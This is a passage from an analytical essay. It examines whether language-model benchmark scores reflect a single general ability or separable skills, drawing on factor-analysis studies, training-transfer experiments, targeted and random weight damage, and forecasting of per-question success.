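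### Rank reversals with only one factor

In the imaginary world with one ability, models never changed rank order between tasks, because only ability and difficulty affected their scores. Once every score also has a task-specific part, reversals are common even though only one factor connects the tasks. If scores are normally distributed, an exact formula gives the frequency of reversals.

Take two models at random and plot the gap between them on one task against the gap on another. The models change places if one gap is positive and the other negative, which puts the point in one of two opposite quarters of the graph. Over many pairs of models, the points form an oval cloud that tilts along the diagonal if the tasks are correlated. Stretching the graph until the cloud is a circle narrows those two quarters from right angles to angles of arccos *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the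 tasks. Together they take up 2 arccos *r* of a full turn of 2π, so

share of pairs that change places = arccos *r* / π.

| Correlation between two tasks | Pairs of models in opposite order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.48 | 34% |
| 0.64 | 28% |
| 0.75 | 23% |
| 0.93 | 12% |
| 1 | 0% |

Even when scores on two tasks correlate at 0.64, 28% of pairs of models rank in opposite order on the two tasks. Reversals like those on SemanticQA are therefore compatible with a general factor.

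Reversals are also most frequent between models of similar ability. If both loadings are 0.8, two models with equal general ability reverse order half the time. Models one standard deviation apart reverse 29% of the time, and models two standard deviations apart only 6% of the time. People choosing between the leading models are comparing models of similar ability, so they will see more reversals than the overall correlation suggests.

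### The evidence for a general factor

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues applied factor analysis to the HELM results of 29 language models. A year later, Ilić and Gignac, working mostly with MMLU subjects, reported a factor on which every task loaded and called it "Artificial General Ability".

Later studies cover many more models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed Artificial Analysis' results for 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which generates random tables of the same size and keeps only factors in the real data that are stronger than chance would produce. Only one factor met this test. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. Haznitrama and colleagues take this as a sign that many benchmarks measure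 the same thing.

This is strong evidence that models that do well on one of those ten benchmarks tend to do well on the others. But if general ability accounts for 75% of the variance in scores on a typical benchmark, two typical benchmarks correlate at about 0.75, and nearly a quarter of model pairs will still be ranked in opposite orders on the two.

The largest sample comes from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns at Oxford. He collected Open LLM Leaderboard results for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, whose makers chose problems on which no language model had yet beaten the average person. The tasks include detecting sarcasm, parsing logical formulas and keeping track of objects that people swap. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64. The correlation was highest, at 0.93, between two tasks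 about recalling the attributes of listed objects. It was lowest, at 0.11, between judging statements about sports and "Web of lies", a puzzle about who is telling the truth.

### Whether the factor is only model size

Kearns argues that the general factor partly reflects the number of parameters in a model rather than its ability. In his ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and 15 of the 19 tasks loaded most heavily on it. Although the analysis did not include model size, a curve based on size alone accounted for 47% of the differences between models on this factor. He concludes that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained as a proxy for size.

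To check, he estimated how well a model of each size should do on each task, subtracted that from its actual score, and correlated the differences between tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue, which measures how much variance the strongest factor captures, fell from 11.70 to 9.34. So most of the common variation remained. Among models of equal size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on others, though about a third of model pairs switch order from one task to another.

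The size of the drop is also what the one-factor model predicts if size is one cause of general ability. Suppose that general ability accounts for 64% of the variance on every task, and that size accounts for 47% of the variance in general ability. Removing size leaves 53% of the general variance, or 0.34, while the specific variance stays at 0.36. The new correlation is then

0.34 / (0.34 + 0.36) = 0.48 (before rounding),

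which matches Kearns's figure. The calculation treats all tasks as alike, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it shows that the drop doesn't count against a general factor. If larger models are better at nearly everything, size explains where general ability comes from, but this doesn't mean that general ability is an illusion.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, combines two ideas. It lets size influence several underlying capabilities, and it assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as a capability grows, starting from the score that guessing would give. This model has three main factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance:

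- The largest involves counting, reading tables and recognizing sentiment, and begins to rise in fairly small models.
- The next involves reasoning steps, sarcasm and judgments about causes, and needs larger models.
- The smallest of the three involves keeping track of changes over several steps, and appears mostly in the largest models.

Including size improved the model on two standard measures that reward fit and penalize complexity, but the S-shaped curve broke up the dominant factor. When Kearns fitted the S-shaped version without size, its three main factors had 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance, almost the same split as with size.

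It's also doubtful that the three factors are separate abilities. All of them rise with model size, so a model that scores high on one tends to score high on the others. The order in which they appear could reflect difficulty. Tasks that only the largest models can do will correlate more with each other than with easy tasks, even if all the tasks draw on the same ability.

Kearns tested the capabilities by predicting scores on a task he had left out of the analysis. The structured model had an average error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components, another way of summarizing the scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. Predictions from size alone were worse than both on all 19 tasks, with an average error of 3.56. If the common factor were only size, these predictions should have been just as accurate.

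### Subtracting general ability

On some benchmarks, scores on different tasks seem to be only weakly related once general ability is accounted for. In *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026) tested 45 models that accept both images and text. Their MDU benchmark has 13 tasks on documents in five languages, including transcribing a page, extracting names, classifying the document and summarizing it. The average correlation between two tasks was +0.66.

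Gabburo and colleagues then calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly scores on two tasks are correlated among models with the same general ability. For each pair of tasks, they measured general ability as a model's mean score on the remaining tasks. The average correlation fell to +0.09, and they conclude that the benchmark measures separable skills.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because a single general ability would produce the same drop. Suppose that one factor is behind all 13 tasks and that every pair correlates at 0.66. Each task then correlates at 0.794 with the mean of the 11 tasks outside its pair, and the square of this is 0.63. The partial correlation is

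(0.66 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) = 0.08.

If general ability is the only thing connecting scores on different tasks, controlling for a perfect measure of it would reduce the correlation between those scores to exactly zero. A correlation near zero therefore shows that the effect of general ability was removed, but it can't show that the tasks depend on more than one ability.

A small change in the method can even make trade-offs appear where none exist. If Gabburo and colleagues had removed the mean of all 13 tasks, including the two in question, the average correlation in this one-factor example would be −0.08, because a model that is above its own average on some tasks must be below it on others, whatever its abilities are. Even with a sound method, a negative partial correlation only describes how models do relative to their general level. Gabburo and colleagues report that transcription trades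 off against extracting meaning, but Qwen3.6 27B ranks fourth of the 45 models both at transcribing text and at extracting names.

The partial correlations are better evidence. They averaged +0.38 for tasks of the same family, such as two kinds of classification, and +0.07 for tasks of different families. Shuffling the 78 pairs at random produced a difference this large less than 1% of the time. One factor can't easily explain this difference.

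Shared methods might partly explain the correlations between tasks in the same family. Both transcription tasks use the same metric, as do both classification tasks. There are only seven same-family pairs, so one unusual model can also have a large effect. The small system dots.ocr transcribes text well, with a score of 75.6, but it answers every request with the same kind of page layout. It therefore scores 0.9 and 0.7 on the two classification tasks, where no other model scores below 10. This failure to follow instructions raises the correlation between those two tasks.

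The metrics can also create a common factor. A Qwen model wrote most of MDU's reference answers, and Gabburo and colleagues found that Qwen models have an advantage over other models of equal size. The advantage averages 8.7 points on tasks that compare answers with a reference, but only 2.7 points on the two tasks that don't. Such an advantage makes scores on the reference-based tasks rise together even if those tasks don't depend on a shared ability.

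Some differences on MDU are still too large and specific to dismiss. Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Qwen3-VL 235B have almost the same average, 66.8 and 66.3. But the older Qwen2.5-VL is 13.5 points better at locating elements on a page, and Qwen3-VL is 9.0 points better at answering questions about tables, a task with more than 2,300 items. A company that wants to read numbers from tables should prefer Qwen3-VL, regardless of the correlations across 45 models.

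### Strong models and middling ones

In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on Bio-VQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs of animals and other organisms. The 24 tasks fell into four groups: naming organisms, recognizing traits, spatial tasks such as counting, and deciding whether two photographs show the same individual. One common factor explained 62.2% of the variance, but the median model moved 5.5 places in the ranking of 18 between groups.

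The 5.5 places mostly follow from the rank correlations between the four groups, which average 0.66. By the definition of a rank correlation, models must then move by about four places (root mean square) between any two groups, and a model's largest move among the four groups will be greater.

Rayeed and colleagues add that the strongest models do well in all four groups. Three models were in the top five in every group, so a buyer who can afford one of them hardly needs a profile. A profile is more useful for weaker models. Phi-3.5-Vision, for example, was in the 8th percentile at naming organisms but the 64th at recognizing individuals.

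As on MDU, tasks correlated more strongly within groups (0.749 on average) than across groups (0.534). But the groups don't correspond exactly to abilities. Recognizing traits and the spatial tasks correlated at 0.927, so Rayeed and colleagues treat them as one construct. At the other extreme, naming organisms and recognizing individuals correlated at only 0.433, and they conclude that performance on one does not predict performance on the other. A sample of 18 models is too small to support that conclusion. A rough 95% interval for this correlation runs from about zero to 0.75, so the two skills may be unrelated or closely related.

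Rayeed and colleagues included reading the text on specimen labels as a check, expecting it to behave differently from the spatial tasks. Scores on it were uncorrelated with scores on the other seven tasks, which correlated with each other at 0.703. For example, InternVL3-38B ranked first at counting but 14th at reading labels.

Two tests of reading text in images rank the same pair of models in opposite orders, even though such reading looks like a separate ability. Qwen3-VL-32B read 90.0% of Bio-VQA's labels correctly and InternVL3.5-38B only 19.2%, but the InternVL model led on MDU's transcription task, 76.5 to 65.5. Transcribing a page is a different task from finding a small label in a photograph, and the scoring differs too, but if reading text were one distinct ability, the order should not reverse by such margins.

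Haznitrama and colleagues came closer to meeting both requirements for construct validity, which are agreement with similar tests and less agreement with different ones. They gave models visual puzzles that require completing a pattern of shapes. Scores correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract patterns, but only at 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. But the first correlation is based on six models and the second on ten at most. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.57 to 0.68.

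### Why one study finds one factor and another finds eight

Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, which they treat as skills. These include general language understanding, comprehension of long documents, answering questions in specialized fields, and precision. Two models had clearly different skill profiles despite nearly equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

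The eight-factor and one-factor findings may be compatible. Forty-four tasks cover a much wider range than ten, which leaves room for more factors. The rules for counting factors also differ. Maimon and colleagues kept every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that it captures more variance than a single task does, and also used a target of 85% of the variance. Random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would produce a largest eigenvalue of about 3, so the eigenvalue criterion can keep factors that consist of noise, which parallel analysis is designed to exclude.

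The correlations determine only the space that the factors span, so an analyst can rotate the axes within it and get different loadings that reproduce the correlations equally well. In the same way, one can describe a position on a map by north and east or by northeast and northwest. Maimon and colleagues assume uncorrelated skills and describe rotations that give each task a high loading on few factors. Such rotations are easier to interpret but tend to split a general factor among several skills. Finding eight named skills is therefore weak evidence against a general ability that contributes to all of them.

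The factors are more useful for showing which tasks belong together, and they often don't group tasks by operation, such as answering questions or summarizing. TriviaQA and GPQA both test question answering, but TriviaQA loads on comprehension of long documents, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, loads on advanced reasoning. A set of math problems and a test of summaries both load on the precision factor. If these groupings hold up, a profile with one score for answering questions and one for summarizing would hide some of the same differences that an average hides. The factor names call for some caution because Maimon and colleagues had two language models propose them from the tasks with the highest loadings.

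### How the choice of models changes the result

Every correlation in these studies also depends on which models the researchers included. Take two tasks with loadings of 0.8, and change only how widely the models differ in general ability:

| Spread of general ability | Correlation between the tasks | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 0.31 | 40% |
| Original | 0.64 | 28% |
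| Twice as wide | 0.88 | 16% |

The tasks and the abilities they require are the same in every row. A researcher who tests everything from tiny models to the best available will find a dominant general factor, while one who compares only leading models will find many reversals, and both can be right about the models they sampled.

This helps explain why small studies of leading models often seem to contradict large ones. The six models on SemanticQA were all fairly capable, so even a strong general factor could have produced weak correlations among them. MDU's models range from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters, which tends to raise correlations. A correlation from one sample is a poor guide to the correlation in another, and someone choosing among five finalists will learn more from comparing those five than from a correlation across 4,395 models.

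Models from the same developer share training data and methods, so they are not independent observations. On MDU, model family alone accounts for 85% of the variance in average scores, while model size accounts for 41%. Forty-five models from a few large families therefore provide less evidence about how abilities correlate than 45 unrelated models would.

### Whether models fail in the same places

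A correlation between tasks shows whether models that do well on one task also tend to do well on another, but someone who wants to combine two models needs to know whether they fail on the same items. That requires correlating the two models' scores across many items or tasks.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, compared the scores of nine leading models on 100 research tasks. In each task, a model searches the web and fills in a grid of 64 cells about one industry, for example the gross profit per vehicle of several carmakers. The rank correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.61 and never exceeded 0.79. Xie and colleagues interpret these imperfect correlations as genuine specialization by subject.

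Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because each model attempted each task only once. If two runs of the same model correlated at only 0.8, a true correlation of 0.76 between two models would be measured as 0.61. Repeating some of the runs would have shown how much of the disagreement was not due to chance.

The ranking of models in this benchmark changes much less across operations than across subjects. Each grid has cells for finding a published number, deriving one from several sources, reasoning about a scenario, and recognizing when sources conflict or no reliable figure exists. GPT-5.5 comes first and Claude Opus 4.7 second on all four. The rankings for deriving and reasoning differ on only one of 36 pairs of models, by a tenth of a point. DeepSeek V4 Pro moves the most, from third on three of the operations to sixth at finding published numbers. These scores average over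 hundreds of cells each, so they are less noisy than scores for single tasks, and all four operations share the same subjects and search tools. Even so, a profile by operation adds little to the ranking here.

A wrong cell can have different causes in different models. To calculate the carmaker BYD's gross profit per vehicle, GPT-5.5 found all the right numbers but applied the profit margin to the revenue of the whole company instead of its car business. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro used the right revenue. In a sample of 500 failed cells, the most common error among the five weaker models was giving a precise number that the evidence didn't support (38%, against 22% for the top four). The top four most often combined the right inputs incorrectly. Xie and colleagues call this a qualitative difference, although both groups made both kinds of error.

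Agreement between models should also be compared with a baseline. If two models each fail 10% of a test's items and their errors are independent, both will fail on 1% of the items. But if half of the items are so easy that neither model ever fails, and each fails 20% of the rest at random, both will fail on 2%. The overlap doubles even though the models share nothing except the half they never fail. Shared failures are better evidence of a shared weakness when there are more of them than item difficulty explains.

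Lee and Kang (2026) found in *LatentMD* a weakness that nearly all models share when a prompt triggers it. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on Markdown, a text format in which a line of three backticks opens a block of code and another such line closes it. If a model puts its whole answer inside such a block and the answer contains smaller blocks, the first inner closing line can end the outer block too early. Marking the outer block with more backticks than any inner one prevents this.

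The models broke the format in an average of 95.5% of their answers when the prompt required an outer block, but in only 8.1% when the prompt forbade one and the model complied. Even when the prompt stated how many backticks the inner text would contain, eight of the nine models almost never chose a safe number of backticks for the outer block. A second model would rarely help as a backup on such prompts, however different the two models' profiles are.

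Lee and Kang also scored content separately from format. Claude Sonnet 4 had the right content in 93.0% of its answers, but about a third of those had a broken format. Gemma 3 27B broke the format in 97% of its answers with the right content. A test that checks only content would count all of these badly formatted answers as successes.

A related test in Python reversed the usual order of models. Models had to write a string enclosed in triple quotation marks that also contained triple quotation marks, which can end the string too early. The three small models produced valid code 97.8% of the time and the four largest 31.7%, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0%. A general factor would predict the opposite. But the test checks only whether the code is valid, so a small model could also pass by leaving out the inner quotation marks.

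## Training and damage experiments: does a gain in one operation carry over?

Correlations compare models that differ in size, data and training at once, whereas an experiment can change a single model. If extracting and explaining depend on the same ability, training that improves a model's extracting should also improve its explaining, and damage to one should harm the other. If they depend on separate abilities, an experiment should be able to change one without changing the other.

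*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of model abilities, warns that a gain that carries over to a second task may come from similar wording, the same answer format or overlapping training data rather than from a shared ability.

### Two kinds of question about time

Benchmark makers commonly divide questions about time into arithmetic, such as working out a date, and semantics, such as telling which of two events came first. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested whether these labels mark real abilities. They split two benchmarks, TRAM and Test of Time, into an arithmetic and a semantic part each. They trained six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on each of the four parts separately, and tested every trained model on all four.

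The training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Trained on | TRAM arithmetic | TRAM semantics | Test of Time arithmetic | Test of Time semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
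| TRAM arithmetic | +23.1 | +11.1 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| TRAM semantics | +3.4 | +15.2 | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| Test of Time arithmetic | −3.2 | −2.9 | +7.6 | +1.4 |
| Test of Time semantics | −1.0 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +6.8 |

The models gained between 6.8 and 23.1 points on the kind of data they had trained on. On the same kind of question from the other benchmark, their scores changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points, with an average of −0.3. On the opposite kind of question from the other benchmark, the average change was −0.9, so it made almost no difference whether the questions had the same label as the training data.

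The only large off-diagonal gain is the 11.1 points from TRAM arithmetic to TRAM semantics. Abbood and colleagues read the models' responses and found that this gain came mostly from format. Both parts of TRAM are multiple-choice, and the scoring program accepts only a letter in a fixed sentence. A model that learns to write this sentence for one part also gets credit on the other for answers that the program couldn't read before. The weakest model started at 10.0% on TRAM semantics, although guessing among four options would give 25%. The median gain was only 1.9 points, so two of the six models must account for nearly nine tenths of the total.

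Abbood and colleagues also reversed the reward, so that a wrong answer in the right format earned more than a correct one. The losses were again largest on the trained data, at 12.9 to 26.0 points, but they spread further than the gains had. Abbood and colleagues take these runs to confirm that the effects are specific to each dataset.

The same runs also give some evidence for the labels. In the other benchmark, accuracy fell by an average of 5.7 points on the same kind of question and 2.4 points on the opposite kind, and it fell more on the same kind for three of the four training sets. The two sets of arithmetic questions may share something that ordinary training failed to improve, or the models may have picked up a habit of giving wrong dates without losing any ability.

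### What the questions about time require

To find out what the questions test, Abbood and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each one on 18 scales, including quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and everyday knowledge. The ratings didn't match the labels. In Test of Time, 679 "semantic" questions got a rating of 3 or more for quantitative reasoning, compared with 41 "arithmetic" ones. This is partly because some "semantic" questions ask how long something lasted or how many events fell within a period.

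They then trained the six models on 428 hard quantitative and logical problems unrelated to time. The models' estimated quantitative and logical abilities rose more than any others, but gains of this size did not improve their accuracy on questions about time, which changed by only −0.06 points.

After models were trained on questions about time, the average estimates of their knowledge and verbal comprehension rose more than those of their calculation or logic. Abbood and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks largely reward remembering how time usually works.

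This conclusion is less secure, because the two Llama models account for about four fifths of the average rise in everyday knowledge. In Gemma 3 4B, the estimate for logical reasoning rose by an average of 0.62 and that for everyday knowledge by only 0.15. The result also depends on the rater. GPT-4o rated the everyday knowledge the questions require at 2.0 on average, while a second rater, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, rated it at 0.4. With Gemini's ratings, knowledge of the social sciences usually rose most, and logic and calculation still barely improved.

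The experiment supports claim B, since competence on one set of arithmetic questions did not carry over to another. But it also casts doubt on profiles that include a score for "temporal arithmetic". A developer could train a model with a low TRAM arithmetic score, raise that score by 23 points, and see almost no change on another test of supposedly the same skill. The designers' labels describe the form of the questions, and a subscore based on them may not measure a skill that applies outside the dataset.

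Larger models may behave differently. When Abbood and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on TRAM arithmetic, it gained 3.9 points there and 3.7 points on Test of Time arithmetic, so nearly the whole gain carried over. This is only one model, and 3.7 points is about 17 of the 462 test questions.

### The same problems, taught in two ways

Abbood and colleagues point out that GRPO has produced transfer in mathematics, so the method doesn't rule out transfer. In the clearest comparison, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of math problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a larger model's solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and got a reward for correct answers.

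| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (math) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning improved math by about the same amount. But imitation made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, while reinforcement learning improved every score in the table. Whether a gain in math carries over to programming therefore depends on the training method.

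So a failure to transfer cannot prove that two tasks have no ability in common. The training may have taught the model something narrower than the shared ability, and another method might have improved performance on both tasks. Abbood and colleagues used one recipe, which trained only a small set of added weights for 400 steps per run. Their result is good evidence about that recipe in small models, but weaker evidence about how abilities are organized.

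Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, repeated this comparison on math-trained models, scoring them separately on calculating, listing cases, simulating a process, retrieving facts and finding errors. Reinforcement learning kept the five scores fairly even. Imitation typically raised one or two sharply and pushed others, such as simulating, below their starting levels.

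The order of training can also matter. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained only on science scored 38.3% on a science test. Further training on math lowered its score to 25.4%, but a model trained on math first and then science scored 40.8%.

### When almost any training helps

Positive transfer can be misleading too. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from each of four fields and measured the gains in percentage points. One field was logic, with problems about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

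| Trained on | Math | Science | Logic | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Other puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic improved math almost as much as training on math did, but training on math improved logic by only 9.0 points. This difference would be surprising if a single shared ability were responsible for the gains. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of math before the experiment, so almost any training of this kind brings out its math ability.

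Some of the science gains may not reflect any improvement in science. Training on math raised the model's score on GPQA, which has four options per question, from about 10% to 19.6%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. The model probably just learned to put its answers in the required form more often.

Another experiment supports the idea that training can bring out abilities a model already has. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught the model any math. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse.

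Several explanations remain possible. The model may have seen the test, since when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the prompt format probably made the model's score before training too low. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random rewards can make a model's existing behavior more usable. Whichever is right, a rise in a Qwen model's math score after training on something else is weak evidence that the two tasks share an ability.

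### What carries over from mathematics

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models with the same models before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in others. The comparison is messy, though, because eight of the 18 got worse even in the fields they had trained on, and the models differ in many ways besides their training data.

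Hu and colleagues trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on 40,000 problems from a single field at a time. Training on math also improved programming but lowered scores on tests that rely on knowledge, such as law and medicine. They conclude that gains carry over between fields with similar patterns of reasoning. That doesn't easily explain why the model trained on knowledge problems got better at math and worse at knowledge problems. Some of the gain also carried over outside math when they trained Llama 3.2 3B on math problems. Its score rose by 6.5 points in math and 1.4 points elsewhere, a small but statistically significant improvement.

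Other experiments have found transfer between less similar tasks. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters only on puzzles. The share of hard olympiad-level math problems that it solved at least once in many attempts rose from 16% to 36%. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports transfer between two kinds of practical work, but its evidence comes from a single training run, which can't identify the cause.

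A few studies have tried to find out what transfers. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) combines two topics with two ways of solving problems to make four sets. Training on a set that shared the test set's approach helped more than training on one that shared its topic. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that training on varied synthetic tasks made a model better at preserving the structure of math problems, but carrying out the steps accurately still required training in the field itself.

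In materials science, *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to predict the bandgap of materials, which affects how well they conduct electricity. This reduced its typical error on another numerical property from 14 to 7.9, but models with this training were no better than before at classifying crystals. The gain may come partly from learning what range of numbers is plausible. Still, these three studies suggest that models have skills broader than one dataset but narrower than "reasoning", and that these skills need not match the categories benchmarks use to report scores.

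### Disabling one ability at a time

Training experiments show whether tasks improve together, while damage experiments can test whether one fails alone. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to disable ten abilities separately, including deduction, quantitative reasoning and recall of facts. For each ability, they had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions that require it. They then calculated an importance for every weight in the model they were testing:

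importance = |slope × weight|.

The slope is the rate at which the model's error on the 2,000 questions changes as the weight changes, so the product estimates the effect of setting that weight to zero. Kim and colleagues did this to the most important 1.024% of the weights in certain layers and tested the damaged model on ten well-known benchmarks. They define the impact of an ability as the share of above-chance performance that disappears:

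impact = (score before − score after) / (score before − score from guessing).

For example, a model that falls from 75% to 50% on a test with four options has lost half of its above-chance performance, so the impact is 0.5.

Most benchmarks depended on several abilities, often not the ones they are known for testing. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended most on temporal and commonsense reasoning. GSM8K, a set of math word problems, depended more on factual knowledge than on quantitative reasoning. Kim and colleagues conclude that labels such as "math" and "logic" don't fully describe what the benchmarks measure.

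However, the method may not have disabled the intended abilities. Without its "quantitative reasoning" weights, Llama 3.1 8B still solved 74.2% of the GSM8K math problems, down from 77.3%. Its score on the factual questions in NQ-Open fell from 17.9% to 13.6%. The impact of quantitative reasoning, meaning the fraction of the score lost, is thus 0.04 on math problems and 0.24 on factual questions. Since factual questions are unlikely to depend on quantitative reasoning six times as much as math problems do, the deleted weights probably supported many abilities, or the remaining weights could still do the arithmetic.

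Kim and colleagues validated the method in two ways. Experts matched sample questions to the right ability 92.2% of the time, and damaging all layers harmed the model far more broadly than damaging the chosen ones. Neither check included a comparison with deleting the same number of random weights, which would show how specific the damage is.

They also report that three models had similar profiles, with an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the same formula would give an average of roughly 0.77 for profiles made of random numbers between 0 and 1, so the 0.64 is not evidence that the models agree.

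### Which abilities fail first

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways, none aimed at a particular ability. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting some of them to zero, silencing neurons, and removing layers. The other three were methods that engineers use to compress models. Wanda and SparseGPT delete less important weights, and GPTQ stores weights less precisely. The models were tested on 16 tasks, each in four formats that had them choose an answer, write it, write it inside a template, or write it twice.

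Wang and Bagci describe the damage with a formula:

share of above-chance performance left = e^(−*n* × *h*).

Here *h* is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and *n* is the fragility of a task in a given format. When a task with a fragility of 1 keeps 80% of its performance, a task with a fragility of 2 keeps 64%, and when the first keeps 50%, the second keeps 25%. As damage increases, the gap between them widens and then narrows, but the more fragile task always loses a larger share of its performance.

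Tasks failed in nearly the same order under different kinds of random damage to a model, with a median correlation of 0.90. Compressing a model led to an order of failures similar to that from random damage, with a median correlation of 0.875.

This resembles the imaginary world with a single ability, where a loss of ability would always affect the hardest tasks first. Fragility did depend on something like difficulty, since tasks failed earlier if the undamaged model preferred the right answer to the best wrong one by only a small margin. But separate abilities would also fail in a fixed order if some were consistently more robust than others. Random damage affects the whole network at once, so it can't show whether one ability could fail while the rest survive. Testing that requires targeted damage, which Kim and colleagues attempted. Wang and Bagci mention earlier work in which damaging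 different components caused different deficits.

Their results also show how easily the effect of an answer format can be mistaken for a difference in ability. Under random damage, fragility was 1.5 times as high when models wrote an answer as when they chose one, 2.5 times as high when they used a template, and 8 times as high when they wrote the answer twice. By the formula, a model that keeps 90% of its performance at choosing answers would keep 43% at writing them twice. But in 69% of the cases where damaged models failed to write an answer twice, they could still write it once. So if a benchmark tests classifying with multiple-choice questions and extracting with a strict template, a model could seem to have selectively lost the ability to extract phrases when it can still find them.

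Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of tasks by how much compression harms them. When they corrected for guessing or compared tasks in the same format, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed in nine of the rankings. This may explain why earlier studies disagree about what compression harms most.

A shared order also makes losses predictable. Wang and Bagci measured how much compression had damaged a model on four tasks, then used each task's fragility in other model families to predict the model's accuracy on the other twelve. The predictions were typically off by about 12 percentage points, compared with 20 or 21 when all tasks were assumed to suffer equally. In the two tasks that tested factual recall, rare answers disappeared first. An average score can understate this loss, so Wang and Bagci recommend testing rare answers directly in fields such as medicine,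 where an uncommon diagnosis may be the important one.

Wang and Bagci found limits to this pattern by testing predictions they had registered in advance. Under GPTQ, models did not share the same order (the median correlation was only 0.095). The order also failed to hold for longer tasks such as step-by-step reasoning and programming, where only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place. Explaining an idiom in free text may be more like these tasks than like naming a capital city, so we can't tell from the shared order whether explaining would fail along with extracting and classifying.

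## Studies of prediction: does a profile tell users more than an average?

Most people look up a model's scores to find out how it will do on work that no benchmark contains. Researchers can therefore compare averages and profiles by how well each predicts success on new tasks. Someone who already uses a model wants to know which requests it will fail, while someone choosing between models wants to know which will do best.

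Users can't use an average score to predict which requests a model will get wrong. If a model scored 80% on a benchmark, the forecast for every new question is an 80% chance of success, easy or hard.

Researchers usually grade forecasts by AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 and 0.6 to two questions that the model gets right, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two that it gets wrong. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Perfect forecasts score 1 and coin flips score 0.5. Using the model's average score as the forecast for every question also scores 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

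AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving all four forecasts would leave it at 0.75. Researchers therefore also check calibration, meaning whether a model succeeds on about 80% of the questions with a forecast of 80%.

### Rating what each question demands

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues begin by measuring what each question requires. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains, both of which make it harder without requiring more ability. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

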